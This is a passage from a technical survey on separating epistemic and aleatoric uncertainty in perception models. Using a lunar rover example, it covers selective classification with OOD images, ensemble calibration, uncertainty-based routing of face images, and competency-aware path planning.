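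Christensen and colleagues cite two further studies from 2026 that report similar difficulties: their own *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* and Baur, Samek and Ma's comparison of methods on chest X-rays. An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so the problem isn't confined to tasks with one label per image.

In their paper on finite ensembles, Christensen and colleagues avoided the problem with corruption by using held-out classes. They counted the estimates as entangled whenever the aleatoric estimate detected the held-out classes better than the epistemic one did. This happened often when they varied network size, and adding ensemble members produced no clear trend.

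Their criterion is useful for choosing an OOD detector, but it is a weaker test of separation. They held horses, ships and trucks out of CIFAR-10, and the remaining classes include deer and cars. If every member of an ensemble splits its probability for a truck between "car" and "aeroplane" in the same way, the members agree, so only the aleatoric estimate is high. The aleatoric estimate is then the better detector for this image, even though the truck isn't ambiguous to a person.

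In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues tested uncertainty methods in active learning. On two tabular data sets, they started with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. Most uncertainty methods did no better than an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples, and none beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, which picks examples whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities. Choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than using the epistemic estimate alone. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, and Hofman and colleagues suggest this is because the images contain little aleatoric uncertainty.

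This looks like the opposite of the DDU result on handwritten digits, where picking by entropy wasted labels on ambiguous images, but the pools were very different. Almost all the images in the digit pool were ambiguous, while in an ordinary pool many high-entropy examples lie near a class boundary, where a new label can still change the network's decisions. Hofman and colleagues add that the estimates may be at fault, rather than the principle of choosing by epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* supports this explanation, arguing that mutual information only estimates the uncertainty that data would remove in the long run, and that the error can be large.

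The same software also produced one case that matches the textbook description. Hofman and colleagues fed a random forest that keeps learning a stream of examples that suddenly moved to a new region with noisy labels. The epistemic estimate rose briefly and fell again as examples accumulated, while the aleatoric estimate stayed high. This was a demonstration, not a benchmark, but it shows that the separation can work when the learner keeps receiving data from the new region.

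### Why the two estimates rise together

A high correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates could mean that the estimators are bad, that difficult images have both kinds of uncertainty, or that the distinction itself is ill defined. These problems need different remedies.

Mucsányi and colleagues favour the explanation that the estimates agree because the estimators are bad. As evidence, they report a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary network. So two estimates on ImageNet need not agree. But this pair may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well either, since the Mahalanobis score had learned to recognise corruption. It might stay low for a clean image of a class with few training examples, where epistemic uncertainty is also high.

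The softmax function can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose two networks choose between "smooth" and "crater edge", and consider how far each network's raw score for "smooth" exceeds its score for "crater edge".

| View | Score differences | Probability of "smooth" | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the class boundary | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.663 | 0.030 |
| Clearly smooth | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.97 and 0.92 | 0.200 | 0.006 |

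The networks disagree by the same amount before the softmax in the two rows, but both estimates are several times lower for the clear view. If that disagreement were equally large for every image, the two estimates would rank the images almost identically, whatever the training set contained. When predictions are confident, the limit on small ensembles described earlier links the estimates even more closely.

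Images can also carry both kinds of uncertainty. On ImageNet, ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones, so a network has learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much correlation this makes inevitable by comparing the labellers' votes with the networks' epistemic estimates, and got at most 0.45. Noise in the votes weakens the measured correlation, so the true figure may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be much higher to explain correlations of 0.78 to 0.99.

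Even with equal amounts of data, ambiguity can make a probability harder to learn. Suppose a learner estimates the probability $p$ of "smooth" for one kind of view by counting labels in $n$ training examples. The variance of its estimate is about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

and the variance-based aleatoric estimate is $p(1-p)$. With 100 examples, the epistemic variance is 0.0025 for an evenly ambiguous view and 0.0001 for one that is smooth 99% of the time. If $n$ were the same for every kind of view, a perfect pair of variance-based estimates would have a rank correlation of 1.

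A perfect pair of entropy-based estimates would not be correlated in this way. By the approximation given earlier, mutual information is the epistemic variance divided by $2p(1-p)$, which leaves $1/(2n)$, or 0.005 nats for both kinds of view, so it depends only on the amount of data. The correlations of 0.78 and above were between entropy-based estimates, so this effect can't explain them, which strengthens the case against the estimators. Judging a pair of estimates by its correlation also requires knowing which measure produced the estimates.

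An ill-defined split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a poor explanation for the correlation between the two estimates. It would explain why researchers disagree about the right answer for an image, but two computed numbers can be correlated or not whether or not their definitions make sense. The objections to the split still need an answer because, if they are correct, better estimators won't settle what the rover's engineers should do with the numbers.

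### Does the split depend on the model?

The house-sale example showed that extra features can make apparent noise predictable. Similarly, someone who knew a coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin toss to argue more broadly that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinguishable only within a particular model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about many practical sources of uncertainty.

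The natural reply is that a distinction can be relative to a model and still be useful. Alamri and colleagues attribute a defence of this kind to Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), whose paper's title describes the dichotomy as "meaningful and indispensable" for machine learning. On this account, the distinction is sound and the problems come from the current mathematical frameworks.

The reply works well for a perception system because its engineers have already chosen the camera, the list of classes and the population of scenes. With these fixed, each possible view has a definite distribution of labels. Heiss and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows this distribution, and epistemic uncertainty as not knowing it.

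### Are two categories enough?

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that researchers use two words for more than two things: how uncertain a model is, how that uncertainty would change with more data, how accurate the model is and how varied the labels are. An earlier version of the paper lists confusions that result. For the rover, these would include assuming that the entropy of a network's prediction matches the spread of the labellers' votes, that the variation between sets of weights equals the uncertainty more data would remove, or that low uncertainty means high accuracy. The last assumption fails when an ensemble is confidently wrong about a shadow.

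Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, go further and argue that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict one another. They propose a spectrum of uncertainties suited to different tasks. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, would keep both kinds and add uncertainty about the domain as a third. Their proposal is similar to the reason for treating distributional uncertainty separately, and a defender of the two-way scheme can accept it by subdividing epistemic uncertainty.

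Young gives an example in which two definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose the rover never drives in a certain valley, and a hidden coin flip has decided whether all of the valley's ground is smooth or all of it is cratered. Given the result of the flip, there is no noise. The mutual information between the flip and the label is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, so anyone who defines epistemic uncertainty as mutual information must call all of the uncertainty epistemic. But many authors also define epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with more training data. More images from the usual routes never show the valley, so by that definition none of the uncertainty is epistemic, and it would all have to be aleatoric even though the aleatoric term is zero.

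Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both definitions in every case. Yet one visit to the valley would answer the question, just as photographs of astronauts would reduce the uncertainty about them. The contradiction disappears if one always specifies which data one could collect.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes an alternative that includes this requirement. It starts with a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is the loss that the model's own probabilities predict for the best available choice, and the reducible part is how much that loss is expected to fall after collecting a specified kind of data.

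Suppose a wrong terrain label has a loss of 1 and the network assigns "crater edge" a probability of 0.3. The best label is "smooth", with an expected loss of 0.3. Suppose a hundred new hill images would lower the probability of an edge to 0.05 with probability 2/3 and raise it to 0.80 with probability 1/3. The best label would then be "smooth" in the first case and "crater edge" in the second, for an average loss of 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.10. Those images would therefore reduce the original uncertainty, measured as expected loss, by 0.20 on average.

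Predicting the benefit of new training images helps an engineer decide whether to pay for them. The prediction takes a lot of computation, however, because it requires estimating how training on data that don't exist yet would change the network. It also relies on the model's own probabilities, so it will be wrong if they are badly wrong. According to the paper, any assessment of trust needs some external check.

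### The missing bias

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, accept the distinction but argue that current methods measure only part of epistemic uncertainty. They list five sources of it. A model may be too simple for the task, its training may push it systematically away from the best solution, it may have seen a sample of data that was unrepresentative by chance, its random starting weights may have affected the result, or the new input may come from a different distribution. Ensembles and similar methods measure how predictions vary, so they miss the systematic errors from the first two sources.

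Error that the epistemic estimate misses turns up in the aleatoric estimate. Suppose a network predicts a mean and a variance. At a certain input, the true values have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, but the network predicts a mean of 12. The average squared error is then $1 + (12-10)^2 = 5$. If the network learns its variance from these errors, its aleatoric estimate will be 5, when the true value is 1. If every member of an ensemble predicts 12, the epistemic estimate is 0.

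Jiménez and colleagues show this with an ensemble trained on artificial data. On the left of their curve, the values oscillate rapidly with almost no noise. The ensemble hadn't learned the oscillation because of regularisation, a set of techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. It reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there, the reverse of the truth.

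A classifier ensemble can also count fixable model error as aleatoric uncertainty. If shadowed ground is smooth 97% of the time but every member gives "smooth" a probability of only 0.70, the aleatoric estimate is 0.611 nats instead of the 0.135 nats implied by the true frequency. An engineer who took "aleatoric" to mean "more training won't help" would leave that error uncorrected.

They also object that the members of a typical ensemble share one training set, so disagreement among them is a poor measure of how much the predictions would change with a different sample of images. Epistemic estimates also aren't comparable between methods that vary different things.

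The artificial benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues suggests the same. Alamri and colleagues report that the uncertainty estimates followed the true variance but responded only weakly to bias, and both groups consider this a defect.

Alamri and colleagues disagree because they regard the bias term in their subjective risk decomposition as a comparison between the model and reality, not as a kind of uncertainty. On their view, an epistemic estimate that ignores this term is working as expected. They also object that both groups used squared error in their experiments. Squared error is symmetric, so it does not distinguish between penalizing a model for outcomes it failed to predict and for outcomes it wrongly predicted.

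The best argument for their view is that it explains why one formula can have several meanings. Disagreement among members has the two roles described earlier, one for a rover that runs a single member and one for a rover that runs the whole ensemble. It has a third role in a version of the decomposition that also averages over training sets, where it enters with a minus sign, as useful diversity. The formula alone doesn't determine which meaning applies, because that depends on what the engineer deploys and which choices are still open.

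That explanation is convincing about the formulas, but it doesn't solve the problem that Jiménez and colleagues raise. Both sides agree that the usual estimates can't detect a mistake that all the ensemble members share. Whether or not this mistake is called epistemic, someone has to check for it before attributing a high aleatoric estimate to the scene.

For familiar scenes, labelled holdout images can show how much of a network's apparent ambiguity is bias. If the network assigns "smooth" a probability of about 0.70 on a group of shadowed views, but 97% of those views are labelled smooth, most of the apparent ambiguity is bias. The same check isn't possible for unfamiliar subjects, such as astronauts, until labelled images of them are available.

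## When to combine the sources and when to keep them apart

Separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are imperfect, and whether a system needs them depends on what it can do with a doubtful prediction. The simplest systems can only act on the prediction or reject it.

### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

Let $p$ be the probability that the predicted class is right if the image is in-distribution, and let $q$ be the probability that the image is in-distribution. If acting on an ordinary mistake costs $a$ and acting on an OOD image costs $b$, the expected cost of accepting the prediction is

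$$q(1-p)\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

When both costs are 1, this simplifies to $1-pq$, where $pq$ is the product score. Ranking images by product score is then equivalent to ranking them by expected cost, so the decision doesn't require the two probabilities separately.

The costs are rarely equal. Mistaking bumpy ground for smooth ground may delay the rover, while driving on with an astronaut in view could injure someone. The table shows what happens to images A and B, which had the same product score, when accepting an OOD image has a cost of 5.

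| Image | $p$ | $q$ | Product | Cost if $b=1$ | Cost if $b=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, crater rim | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.539 | 0.461 | 0.541 |
| B, odd shape near the horizon | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.539 | 0.461 | 2.261 |

For image B, the calculation is 0.55 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.45 × 5 = 2.261. If stopping has a loss of 1, the rover should drive on at A and stop at B. No threshold on the product score can produce both decisions.

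The planner needs only one number, the expected cost, to choose between two options. But an engineer can't compute the expected cost from the product score and needs $p$ and $q$ separately, both at the start and whenever the costs change, for example when the rover leaves an empty plain and approaches a base. Combining the sources is harmless as long as the combination includes the costs.

The formula assigns the full cost $b$ to every accepted OOD image, even if the label is right. Suppose instead that only wrong labels incur a cost, and that the network labels the ground correctly in 70% of OOD images. The expected cost for image B falls to 0.011 + 0.45 × 0.30 × 5 = 0.686, and the rover should drive on. The decision can therefore depend on the network's accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, which is hard to estimate without examples of them.

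### Selective classification with OOD images

A selective classifier is one that can decline to answer. Researchers who study such classifiers usually assume that all the inputs are in-distribution, and researchers who study OOD detection usually ignore ordinary mistakes. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a system that faces both problems. In their formulation, rejecting an in-distribution image has a cost $k$ and rejecting an OOD image is free. In the notation used here, the rule is to reject an image if

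$$a\,(1-p) + b\,\frac{1-q}{q} > k$$

Their version replaces $(1-q)/q$ with a ratio of densities, which measures how likely the image is among OOD images relative to in-distribution ones. The two ratios differ only by a constant factor, which depends on how common OOD images are.

If $b$ is 0, the system should reject images whose top-class probability is low, which is the standard rule for avoiding mistakes. If $a$ is 0, it should reject images that are relatively likely under the OOD distribution. If $a$ and $b$ are both nonzero, the system can't rely on either quantity alone.

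The product score fits into the same framework. Some algebra turns the condition $pq < t$ into

$$(1-p) + t\,\frac{1-q}{q} > 1-t$$

A threshold of $t$ on the product is therefore the best rule when $a = 1$, $b = t$ and $k = 1-t$. Since $t$ is below 1, no threshold gives an accepted OOD image more weight than an ordinary mistake. A stricter threshold makes the rover more cautious about everything, but can't make it much more cautious about astronauts than about bumpy ground.

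*SCOD* (2024) arrives at a rule with the same shape. It represents each image by two numbers, as a point in a plane, and separates accepted images from rejected ones with a straight line. Images on the line may be accepted or rejected at random. The method learns the rule from in-distribution images plus an unlabelled mixture of in-distribution and OOD images. Such a mixture is realistic for a rover, whose drive logs would contain unsorted images of empty terrain and astronauts.

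Narasimhan and colleagues also show why a softmax threshold can fail completely. Suppose the rover sees a crater rim equally likely to be "smooth" or "crater edge". In another view, there is a 90% chance that the right label is "astronaut", a class missing from the training data, and a 5% chance each for "smooth" and "crater edge". Because softmax divides all the probability among the terrain classes, even a perfect softmax classifier would output 0.5 and 0.5 for both views.

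For one unseen class, they prove that the best rule rejects an image when its largest softmax value is *above* a threshold, the opposite of the usual practice. The threshold varies by image and depends on the probability of the unseen class, so the result doesn't imply that confident predictions are generally worse than less confident ones.

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that improving OOD detection often directly worsens performance on the combined task. Which method works best also depends on the share of OOD images, their type, and how serious each type of error is. One benchmark's ranking of methods may therefore not hold for a rover that rarely encounters astronauts.

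SIRC, a method by Xia and Bouganis, combines a score for ordinary mistakes with a score for OOD images. Narasimhan and colleagues consider it effective but heuristic. They propose plugging two existing scores into their optimal rule instead, and report competitive results on image benchmarks. But the rule depends on the distribution of OOD images, which is unknown in advance. An engineer with only in-distribution data has to substitute an off-the-shelf OOD score for the rule's density ratio, and the optimality proof then guarantees little.

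### Calibrating both sources before combining them

A cost calculation depends on accurate probabilities. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, their product can be right on average even though the expected costs are wrong. Tuning a single constant, as PaRCE does, can't correct both errors.

Heiss and colleagues address a similar problem in ensembles. How much the members disagree depends on the learning rate, batch size and other settings, which engineers usually choose for accuracy. So there is no reason to expect the members to disagree by the right amount, or the errors in the aleatoric and epistemic parts to go in the same direction.

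Their method, JUCAL (Joint Uncertainty Calibration), corrects an ensemble with two constants. Let $f_i$ be the raw scores of member $i$ and $\bar f$ the average over all members. JUCAL replaces the raw scores by

$$\tilde f_i = \frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_i-\bar f)}{c_1}$$

and then applies the softmax to each member and averages the results. The constant $c_1$ is a temperature, which mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty. The constant $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the disagreement between members, which adjusts epistemic uncertainty. JUCAL selects the pair of constants with the lowest log loss on a labelled calibration set.

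Suppose a two-member ensemble chooses between "smooth" and "crater edge", and the calibration gives $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_2 = 3$. The table lists each member's score for "smooth" minus its score for "crater edge", and the averaged probability of "smooth" before and after the correction.

| View | Score differences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.1 and 1.9 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar | 3.0 and 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

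The ensemble's confidence rises for the familiar view and falls sharply for the unfamiliar one. Temperature scaling the averaged prediction would have moved both probabilities in the same direction.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL mainly on six text classification tasks, with ensembles of fine-tuned language models. They report that it reduced log loss by up to 15% and the average size of prediction sets by up to 20%. A prediction set is a list of classes long enough to contain the true label in, for example, 99% of cases. If a person has to step in only when a set contains more than one class, shrinking the average set from 1.2 classes to 1.1 could halve the cost of human help.

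The savings in computation may matter more for a robot. An ensemble of five with JUCAL did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50 on most data sets and measures, with about a tenth of the computation per prediction. The calibration took a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

Not all of the improvement comes from the second constant. A simpler method, which applies one temperature to every member before averaging, also improved the ranking of uncertain inputs and produced smaller prediction sets.

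After calibration, the epistemic estimate of the 50-member ensembles fell on all six tasks when the training set grew from 10% of the data to all of it. The aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic decline. This is how the two estimates should behave. In Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the aleatoric estimate usually fell as well. The two studies used different tasks and models, so calibration may not be the only reason their results differ.

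JUCAL has two limitations that matter for the rover. It multiplies the members' disagreement by $c_2$, so it cannot create disagreement when all the members make the same mistake. It also learns $c_2$ from calibration data. If those data contain only empty terrain, $c_2$ reflects disagreement about unusual craters and may not suit astronauts. Heiss and colleagues describe their paper as preliminary and note that they used rather large calibration sets.

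JUCAL handles the two sources of uncertainty separately during calibration, then combines them in its final output, a single list of class probabilities. This suits a system that only has to accept or reject a prediction.

### Responses that depend on the cause

When a rover is uncertain about what it sees, it can drive on, stop, move for a better view, switch on another sensor or ask a person on Earth. Its engineers can also label more images. The benefit of each response depends on the reason for the uncertainty.

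| Response | Ambiguous crater rim | Astronaut |
|---|---|---|
| Label more such images | Little benefit, since the labels would conflict | The next network can learn to recognise astronauts |
| Move for a better view | May show where the ground drops | Still unfamiliar, and the rover may get too close |
| Use a depth sensor | May measure the slope directly | Shows an obstacle, but not what it is |
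| Ask a person | People may disagree too | A person recognises it immediately |

No rule based only on the product score can choose different responses for images A and B, however well calibrated the score is.

A combined score can still guide the choice of response when different causes produce scores in different ranges, as they mostly did on the lunar images. An engineer could set one threshold at 0.3 for calling a person and a higher one for moving the camera, but this rule would fail for unfamiliar objects that blend into the terrain.

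Separate estimates can also lead to the wrong choice. If a rover's camera captures an astronaut and every member of the ensemble splits its probability between two terrains in the same way, the estimates indicate an ambiguous view rather than an unfamiliar one, and the rover drives closer. The rover would have stayed where it was if it had used a combined score and a fixed rule to stop when that score was low.

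Choosing a response by cause is better than always stopping only if the rover identifies the cause reliably enough. Suppose the right response carries a penalty of 1, the wrong response a penalty of 5, and stopping a penalty of 2 whatever the cause. If the rover identifies the cause correctly with probability $r$, the average penalty for choosing by cause is $r + 5(1-r) = 5-4r$. This is lower than the penalty for stopping only if $r$ is above 0.75. The paired estimates are strongly correlated in benchmarks, so it is doubtful that a typical ensemble would reach that level.

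### Sorting faces by the cause of uncertainty

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on photographs of faces. Ten people had labelled each face with one of eight emotions. If they disagreed, the system should report the expression as ambiguous. If the image had been degraded, for example with noise or blur, the system should reject it and pass it to a person.

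The system uses five trained copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and applies the entropy decomposition to their predictions. It rejects an image as unfamiliar if the epistemic estimate exceeds a threshold. If only the aleatoric estimate exceeds its threshold, the system reports the ambiguity. If neither does, it outputs the most likely emotion. Rejecting the image when both estimates exceed their thresholds is the more cautious choice.

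The first check was whether each estimate tracked its own source of uncertainty. The table gives AUROC values and a comparison with a single network trained on the full distribution of the ten votes.

| Score | Detecting disputed faces | Detecting altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Epistemic estimate | 0.861 | 0.599 |
| Network trained on votes | 0.910 | 0.526 |

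The epistemic estimate is slightly better than the aleatoric estimate at detecting altered images and slightly worse at detecting disputed faces. But it detects disputed faces far better than it detects altered images, which is a bad sign for a rule that uses it to reject altered images.

In their main test, Inoshita and Ueno mixed clean and altered images in equal numbers and set the threshold to reject 70% of the altered ones. The epistemic estimate kept 18.0% of the ambiguous clean faces, while the largest softmax value of a single network kept 9.8%. They describe this as a roughly 1.8-fold improvement.

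However, a system that rejected 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. Both scores are therefore worse than chance at separating ambiguous faces from altered images, because ambiguous faces score as more suspicious than many altered images. Across all thresholds, the area under the curve is 0.424 for the epistemic estimate and 0.376 for softmax, both below the 0.5 expected from chance. A small classifier trained on several uncertainty measures reached 0.476 on types of alteration that it had not seen in training. Random rejection isn't a practical alternative, because it would also discard most of the clear faces.

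In a comparison averaged over 30 random seeds, more than half of the improvement came from using an ensemble, and the rest came from separating out its epistemic uncertainty. The area was 0.396 for a single network's softmax value, 0.453 for the ensemble's total entropy and 0.492 for its epistemic estimate.

Inoshita and Ueno's comparison uses only the epistemic estimate to reject OOD images, which weakens their claim that no single score could reject these images while keeping ambiguous ones. The system needs the aleatoric estimate afterwards, to separate ambiguous faces from clear ones among the remaining images.

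The epistemic estimate did better on 176 images that contained no face, with an AUROC of 0.754. On faces from a different data set, it reached only 0.538. A warning would have been useful there, because accuracy was about 0.71, compared with 0.857 on the original test set. Inoshita and Ueno, however, regard the low AUROC as desirable, since the change in the data was mild.

They found that a single network's softmax value worked better than the epistemic estimate for simply rejecting likely mistakes, and took a fifth as much computation. They recommend the decomposition only to those who need to treat the two groups differently.

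### A planner with a score and a map

Pohland and Tomlin tested what a rover gains when its planner uses the location of uncertainty in the image. Their planner samples 128 possible paths, each covering the next six seconds. The baseline version uses no competency information. It picks the path that makes the most progress and leaves the vehicle facing the goal.

The other versions use the whole-image PaRCE score, a region map that rates the familiarity of each part of the image, or both. They also differ in how they respond when a value falls below 0.8. A turning planner backs up for one second and then turns. A path-choosing planner discards every path that crosses an unfamiliar region, picks the best of the rest, and backs up only if none is left. The path-choosing planner that has both the score and the map uses the map only when the score is low.

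The rover drove ten times in each of five simulated scenarios, which involved an astronaut, a habitat and two sets of ladders. A trial counted as a success if the rover reached its goal in time, even if it had hit something on the way. The paper gives both overall and per-scenario results, but they don't match for the planners that use a map. The table shows the published overall figure first, then the average of the five scenarios.

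| Information | Response | Success | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% / 62% | 70% / 70% |
| Whole-image score | Turn | 10% / 10% | 4% / 4% |
| Region map | Turn | 90% / 84% | 10% / 8% |
| Region map | Choose path | 88% / 92% | 8% / 16% |
| Both | Turn | 88% / 76% | 2% / 10% |
| Both | Choose path | 100% / 92% | 4% / 14% |

In both sets of figures, the whole-image score prevents most collisions but also keeps the rover from making progress. The score drops whenever an unfamiliar object is in view, even if the way ahead is clear. In one scenario, the goal was in front of the habitat, an unfamiliar object. The baseline planner reached the goal in all ten trials without a collision, while the planner using only the whole-image score never reached it.

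Adding a map raises the success rate to at least 76%. It is less certain whether adding the whole-image score to the map helps further. When the planner chooses paths, the published overall success rate is 100% with both and 88% with the map alone. But the scenario averages are 92% for both planners, with similar collision rates.

The type of response mattered most when the rover had to drive between the two sets of ladders. With both kinds of information, the turning planner failed in all ten trials and the path-choosing planner succeeded in nine. Presumably, turning away from one set of ladders pointed the rover towards the other.

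This is evidence for locating uncertainty rather than separating its causes. Still, the planner that uses both the score and the map partly sorts images by cause. For the crater rim in image A, the score of 0.539 would make the planner check the map. Every region there should look familiar, so it would drive on. For image B, it would find the odd shape and choose a path around it.

Driving on may be wrong for image A, where the rover may be about to enter a crater. The experiment shows how well the planners avoid unfamiliar objects, but not how well they handle ambiguous ground like this, because they choose paths by distance, heading and competency without using the predicted terrain class. A wrong label therefore had no direct effect on the drive.

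### Predicting errors without separating their causes

Rabiee and Biswas take a different approach, called introspective perception. They train a second network to predict from the raw sensor data how wrong the perception system's output will be. This training needs no human labels, because the robot can compare its output with that of a better sensor or with its own later, more accurate estimate of the same thing. If only a few robots in a fleet carry an expensive sensor, their recordings can train the error predictor for the whole fleet.

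In one application, the robot tracks its position by matching points across camera images, which is called visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). The second network learned to rate points on reflections, pedestrians and the robot's own moving shadow as unreliable, and the system gave those points less weight. On a campus, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres, and the error in the estimated movement fell from 9.2% to 5.9%. On KITTI, a standard driving data set with few difficult scenes, this error stayed at 0.77%.

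A combined estimate was sufficient for the robot because giving an unreliable point less weight is the right response whether the cause is glare, a shadow or an unfamiliar surface.

The second network learns from every recorded error, including any that more training of the perception system would have prevented. Its output is therefore better understood as a combined estimate of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, although Rabiee and Biswas describe its task as estimating aleatoric uncertainty. The network also depends on the perception system it was trained with, so engineers have to update it whenever they change that system.

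A test in a simulated city compared the error predictor with an ensemble of three networks at predicting large errors in estimated distance. The error predictor took 17 milliseconds per image, and the ensemble took 245. The table gives the log loss and the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors caught. Lower log loss is better, and it can be negative here.

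| Method | F1, familiar city | F1, new neighbourhood | Log loss, familiar city | Log loss, new neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error predictor | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.87 | −0.81 |
| Ensemble | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.82 | −0.77 |

The error predictor gives better probabilities, but the ensemble classifies errors better, and its advantage grows in the new neighbourhood. This is consistent with the error predictor being a learned model, which can be less reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

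Engineers can still look for causes afterwards. Rabiee and Biswas grouped the image patches where the second network predicted errors, using the features that network had computed. One group consisted mostly of reflections and glare, and the other of dark stripes at the bottom of walls. For someone repairing a robot, these groups may be more useful than the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic", because they describe things one can photograph or remove. Rabiee and Biswas inspected the groups by eye and left a quantitative test to future work.

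### Forecasting whether a task will succeed

Someone who assigns a task to a robot wants to know whether the robot will succeed, but high uncertainty doesn't always mean a low chance of success. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, studied a simulated robot arm that had 30 seconds to push a ball to a target. They trained an ensemble of generative models, each of which can simulate how the arm and ball will move. They used the entropy decomposition to split the uncertainty of these simulations into epistemic and aleatoric parts, and counted how often the ball reached the target.

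| Condition | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Forecast success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.505 | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Random noise in the arm's actions | 0.794 | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Starting states outside the training range | 0.843 | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

Total uncertainty is highest for the unfamiliar starting states, but the forecast is worse for the noisy arm. Acharya and colleagues explain that the noise causes more variation near the boundary between success and failure. Uncertainty about the exact path of the ball does little harm to the forecast if every plausible path ends at the target.

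The two forecasts below 99% warrant different responses. The noisy arm's 75.2% comes from models trained on that noise, so it may be a fair estimate of the risk. The 84.3% comes from models simulating states that weren't in their training data, and the high epistemic estimate is a reason to check that forecast before relying on it. The paper doesn't compare either forecast with how often the arm actually succeeded.

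The method of Acharya and colleagues doesn't fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. Noise in the actions raised the epistemic estimate by 0.132 bits and the aleatoric estimate by 0.157 bits. They plan to examine whether the method counts some uncertainty twice.

*Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (2022) covers only aleatoric uncertainty. *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers, also estimates epistemic uncertainty and lets that estimate influence how the model learns the aleatoric one. It does this because small uncertainties accumulate over a long forecast, and the interaction between the two kinds can greatly change the predicted outcomes.

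### Setting and checking thresholds

A combined probability is easier to check than separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates. A labelled holdout set can show whether the probability is calibrated, but an epistemic estimate of 0.1 nats doesn't correspond to any error rate one could check. The threshold on the epistemic estimate may also need resetting after an upgrade to a larger network.

Keeping the estimates separate also requires two thresholds, and the epistemic one is harder to set. Inoshita and Ueno chose thresholds to meet targets such as rejecting a given share of OOD images, which requires examples of OOD images. A threshold that rejects 70% of noisy faces may reject a different share of blurred ones. The alternative is to set the threshold using only familiar images and accept a fixed rate of false alarms. If each alarm goes off for 5% of familiar images, the rover reacts needlessly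 to between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how often the alarms coincide.

These difficulties are a reason to use a combined score when the rover can only stop or drive on, provided the score accounts for the actual consequences of each choice. The same is true when one response suits every cause of uncertainty, as with the unreliable points in visual SLAM. Separate estimates are worth the extra work when different causes require different responses and the engineer has tested the estimates on images from the rover's surroundings and shown that they identify the cause often enough to work better than a fixed response.

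A system can combine the two sources for one use and keep them apart for another. ALICE and PaRCE compute the class probability and the in-distribution probability separately before multiplying them, so the rover can act on a single expected loss while it drives and store both factors with each image. Engineers can then use the in-distribution probability to pick out unfamiliar scenes for labelling, without adding many more images of crater rims to the next training set.

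## Region maps computed from a combined score

The rover that drove between the two sets of ladders needed a region map as well as a score. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (July 2024, four months before the PaRCE paper) compares five ways of making such maps. The score in these experiments is the product of a class probability from one logistic regression and an in-distribution probability from another. If the score falls below a threshold, the system computes a map.

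### Five ways to make a map

Cropping is the simplest method. Pohland and Tomlin cut the image into a grid of rectangles, compute the competency score of each rectangle as if it were a whole image, and mark the rectangles with the lowest scores. They tuned the height and width of the rectangles for the best results. One likely weakness is that the network was trained on whole images, so a rectangle of black sky with no terrain can get a low score even though sky is common in the training images.

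The other four methods first divide the image into segments with the Felzenszwalb algorithm, which merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Ideally, the astronaut becomes one segment and the ground another.

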